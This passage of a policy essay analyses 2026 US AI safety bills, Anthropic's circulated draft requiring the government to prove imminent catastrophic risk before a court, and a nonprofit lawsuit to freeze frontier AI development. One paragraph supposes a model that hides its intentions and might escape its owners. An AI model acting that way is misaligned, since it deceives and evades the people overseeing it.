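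A House draft from June 2026, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), tied the acceptable level of protection against catastrophic risk to a model's "anticipated benefits." Under the letter's standard, benefits can't make up for unmanageable risks. If benefits can justify weaker safeguards, a company that expects its model to cure diseases can argue for accepting more danger, and the company usually estimates those benefits itself.

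Representative Jay Obernolte, who was behind that draft, followed it in July with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose full name refers to risk oversight, national transparency, independent evaluation and reporting. That month Senator Mark Warner of Virginia also published a bill on pre-release testing. The bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model by its abilities rather than by the computation used to train it. It covers any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. This definition avoids Newsom's objection to SB 1047, but someone has to test a model, or at least estimate its abilities, before knowing whether the bill would cover it.

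By September, senators from both parties were negotiating a broader bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care is close to the final version of SB 1047, but the power to block a model would go further, depending on what the government had to show first. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

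The same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill for mandatory safety reviews, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. He asked for unanimous consent, which skips the vote but fails if any senator objects, and Ted Cruz of Texas objected. The defeat therefore doesn't show how the other 98 senators would have voted. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner promised to try again.

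Meanwhile, President Trump hosted the heads of the AI companies at the White House, where they signed their voluntary accord. House Speaker Mike Johnson joined them and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

### Anthropic's draft and the reversed burden

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the bill would apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. The Next Web reported that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It also said that the organisations evaluating models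 would not need a licence, and that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

The draft's test for blocking a model matters more than its thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion, because the test reverses the letter's burden of proof. The thresholds are not especially high, and SB 53 uses very similar figures to define a catastrophic risk.

When the evidence is inconclusive, the letter's standard stops the developer, but Anthropic's draft lets the model go on sale because it requires the government to justify stopping the developer. A model with a 7% chance of being dangerous would fail the letter's test but almost certainly pass the draft's, because a court could hardly call a catastrophe imminent when the model is probably harmless.

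The word "imminent" makes the government's task even harder. If testers found that a model hid its intentions and had a one in five chance of escaping from its owners within three years, the risk would be terrible but might not count as imminent. Loss of control could develop slowly as AI systems take over more and more research and security work, and by the time a disaster was plainly imminent, people might no longer be able to prevent it. People could also copy the model in an afternoon, before a judge finished hearing evidence that might take weeks to present.

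A reasonable argument for involving a court is that an agency that can block any model could use that power to punish a company the president dislikes or to help one he likes. Amodei had asked in June for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and the danger is real when one department decides alone.

A court can protect companies without shifting the burden of proof to the regulator. A drug company that thinks the FDA has rejected its product unfairly can sue, and a judge examines whether the agency had good reasons. The drug stays off the market while the case is decided. Legislators could do the same for AI by letting a regulator refuse permission and the developer appeal.

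The draft is also weaker than what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for in public. In both June and November, he said the government should be able to block models with "unacceptable" risks, and a risk can be unacceptable long before it is imminent. After the criticism, Anthropic did promise to rewrite the part about which state laws the draft would override, calling its wording "not precise enough".

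### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

While Congress was still debating, four non-profit groups sued frontier AI developers under an existing California law. Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI filed the suit in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the groups want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. They complain that no other industry is allowed to treat the development of unsafe products, "much less ones that could kill us all", as inevitable.

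Such an order would go further than the six-month pause the 2023 letter called for. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) emphasises biological weapons and cyberattacks, which may be easier to explain to a judge than superintelligence.

The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. They call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

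Since 2004, private plaintiffs suing under California's Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an advocacy group can meet this requirement by showing that it spent staff time responding to a threat to its mission.

The plaintiffs also have to show that the practices are against the law. To show that a practice is "unlawful", they normally need to identify another law that it breaks. No California statute forbids building AGI, so they would have to rely on a more general law, such as the one against public nuisances. They could argue that a practice is "unfair" because its harm outweighs its usefulness, a test that some California courts have applied. A judge would then have to weigh a possible catastrophe against possible cures for disease, a comparison that has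 divided economists and philosophers.

The plaintiffs have the burden of proof, but they only have to meet the ordinary civil standard by showing that the companies are more likely than not acting unlawfully or unfairly. They don't have to show that a catastrophe is more likely than not, which even Amodei's 25% estimate would not support. Imposing a 25% risk of catastrophe on people who never agreed to it might well be unfair.

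The executives' own warnings are useful because a company can't easily dismiss its chief executive's public statements as outsiders' speculation. The companies can answer that these were personal guesses about the whole industry, and that a general warning doesn't show that any particular model is dangerous. They might add that punishing candour would discourage executives from voicing their fears.

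If the groups ask for a temporary order while the case continues, the judge would consider how likely they are to win and which side would suffer more from a wrong decision. California courts weigh these on a sliding scale, so a plaintiff facing greater harm can get an order with a weaker case. This resembles the second sentence of the letter's standard. But the plaintiff still needs some real chance of winning, and the companies could cite billions of dollars in losses from an order.

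The judge might also decline to rule on the question. California courts sometimes refuse to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complicated economic policy, because they consider that the work of legislators and regulators. Whether any company in the country may build more powerful AI is a very large policy question. Even if the plaintiffs won completely, the ruling would bind only the companies in the case, and their competitors could keep building more powerful AI.

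Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) covered the suit the day after the groups filed it. On that day, according to Bot Mutiny, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. Unless a judge orders otherwise, the companies can keep training models while the plaintiffs try to prove their case.
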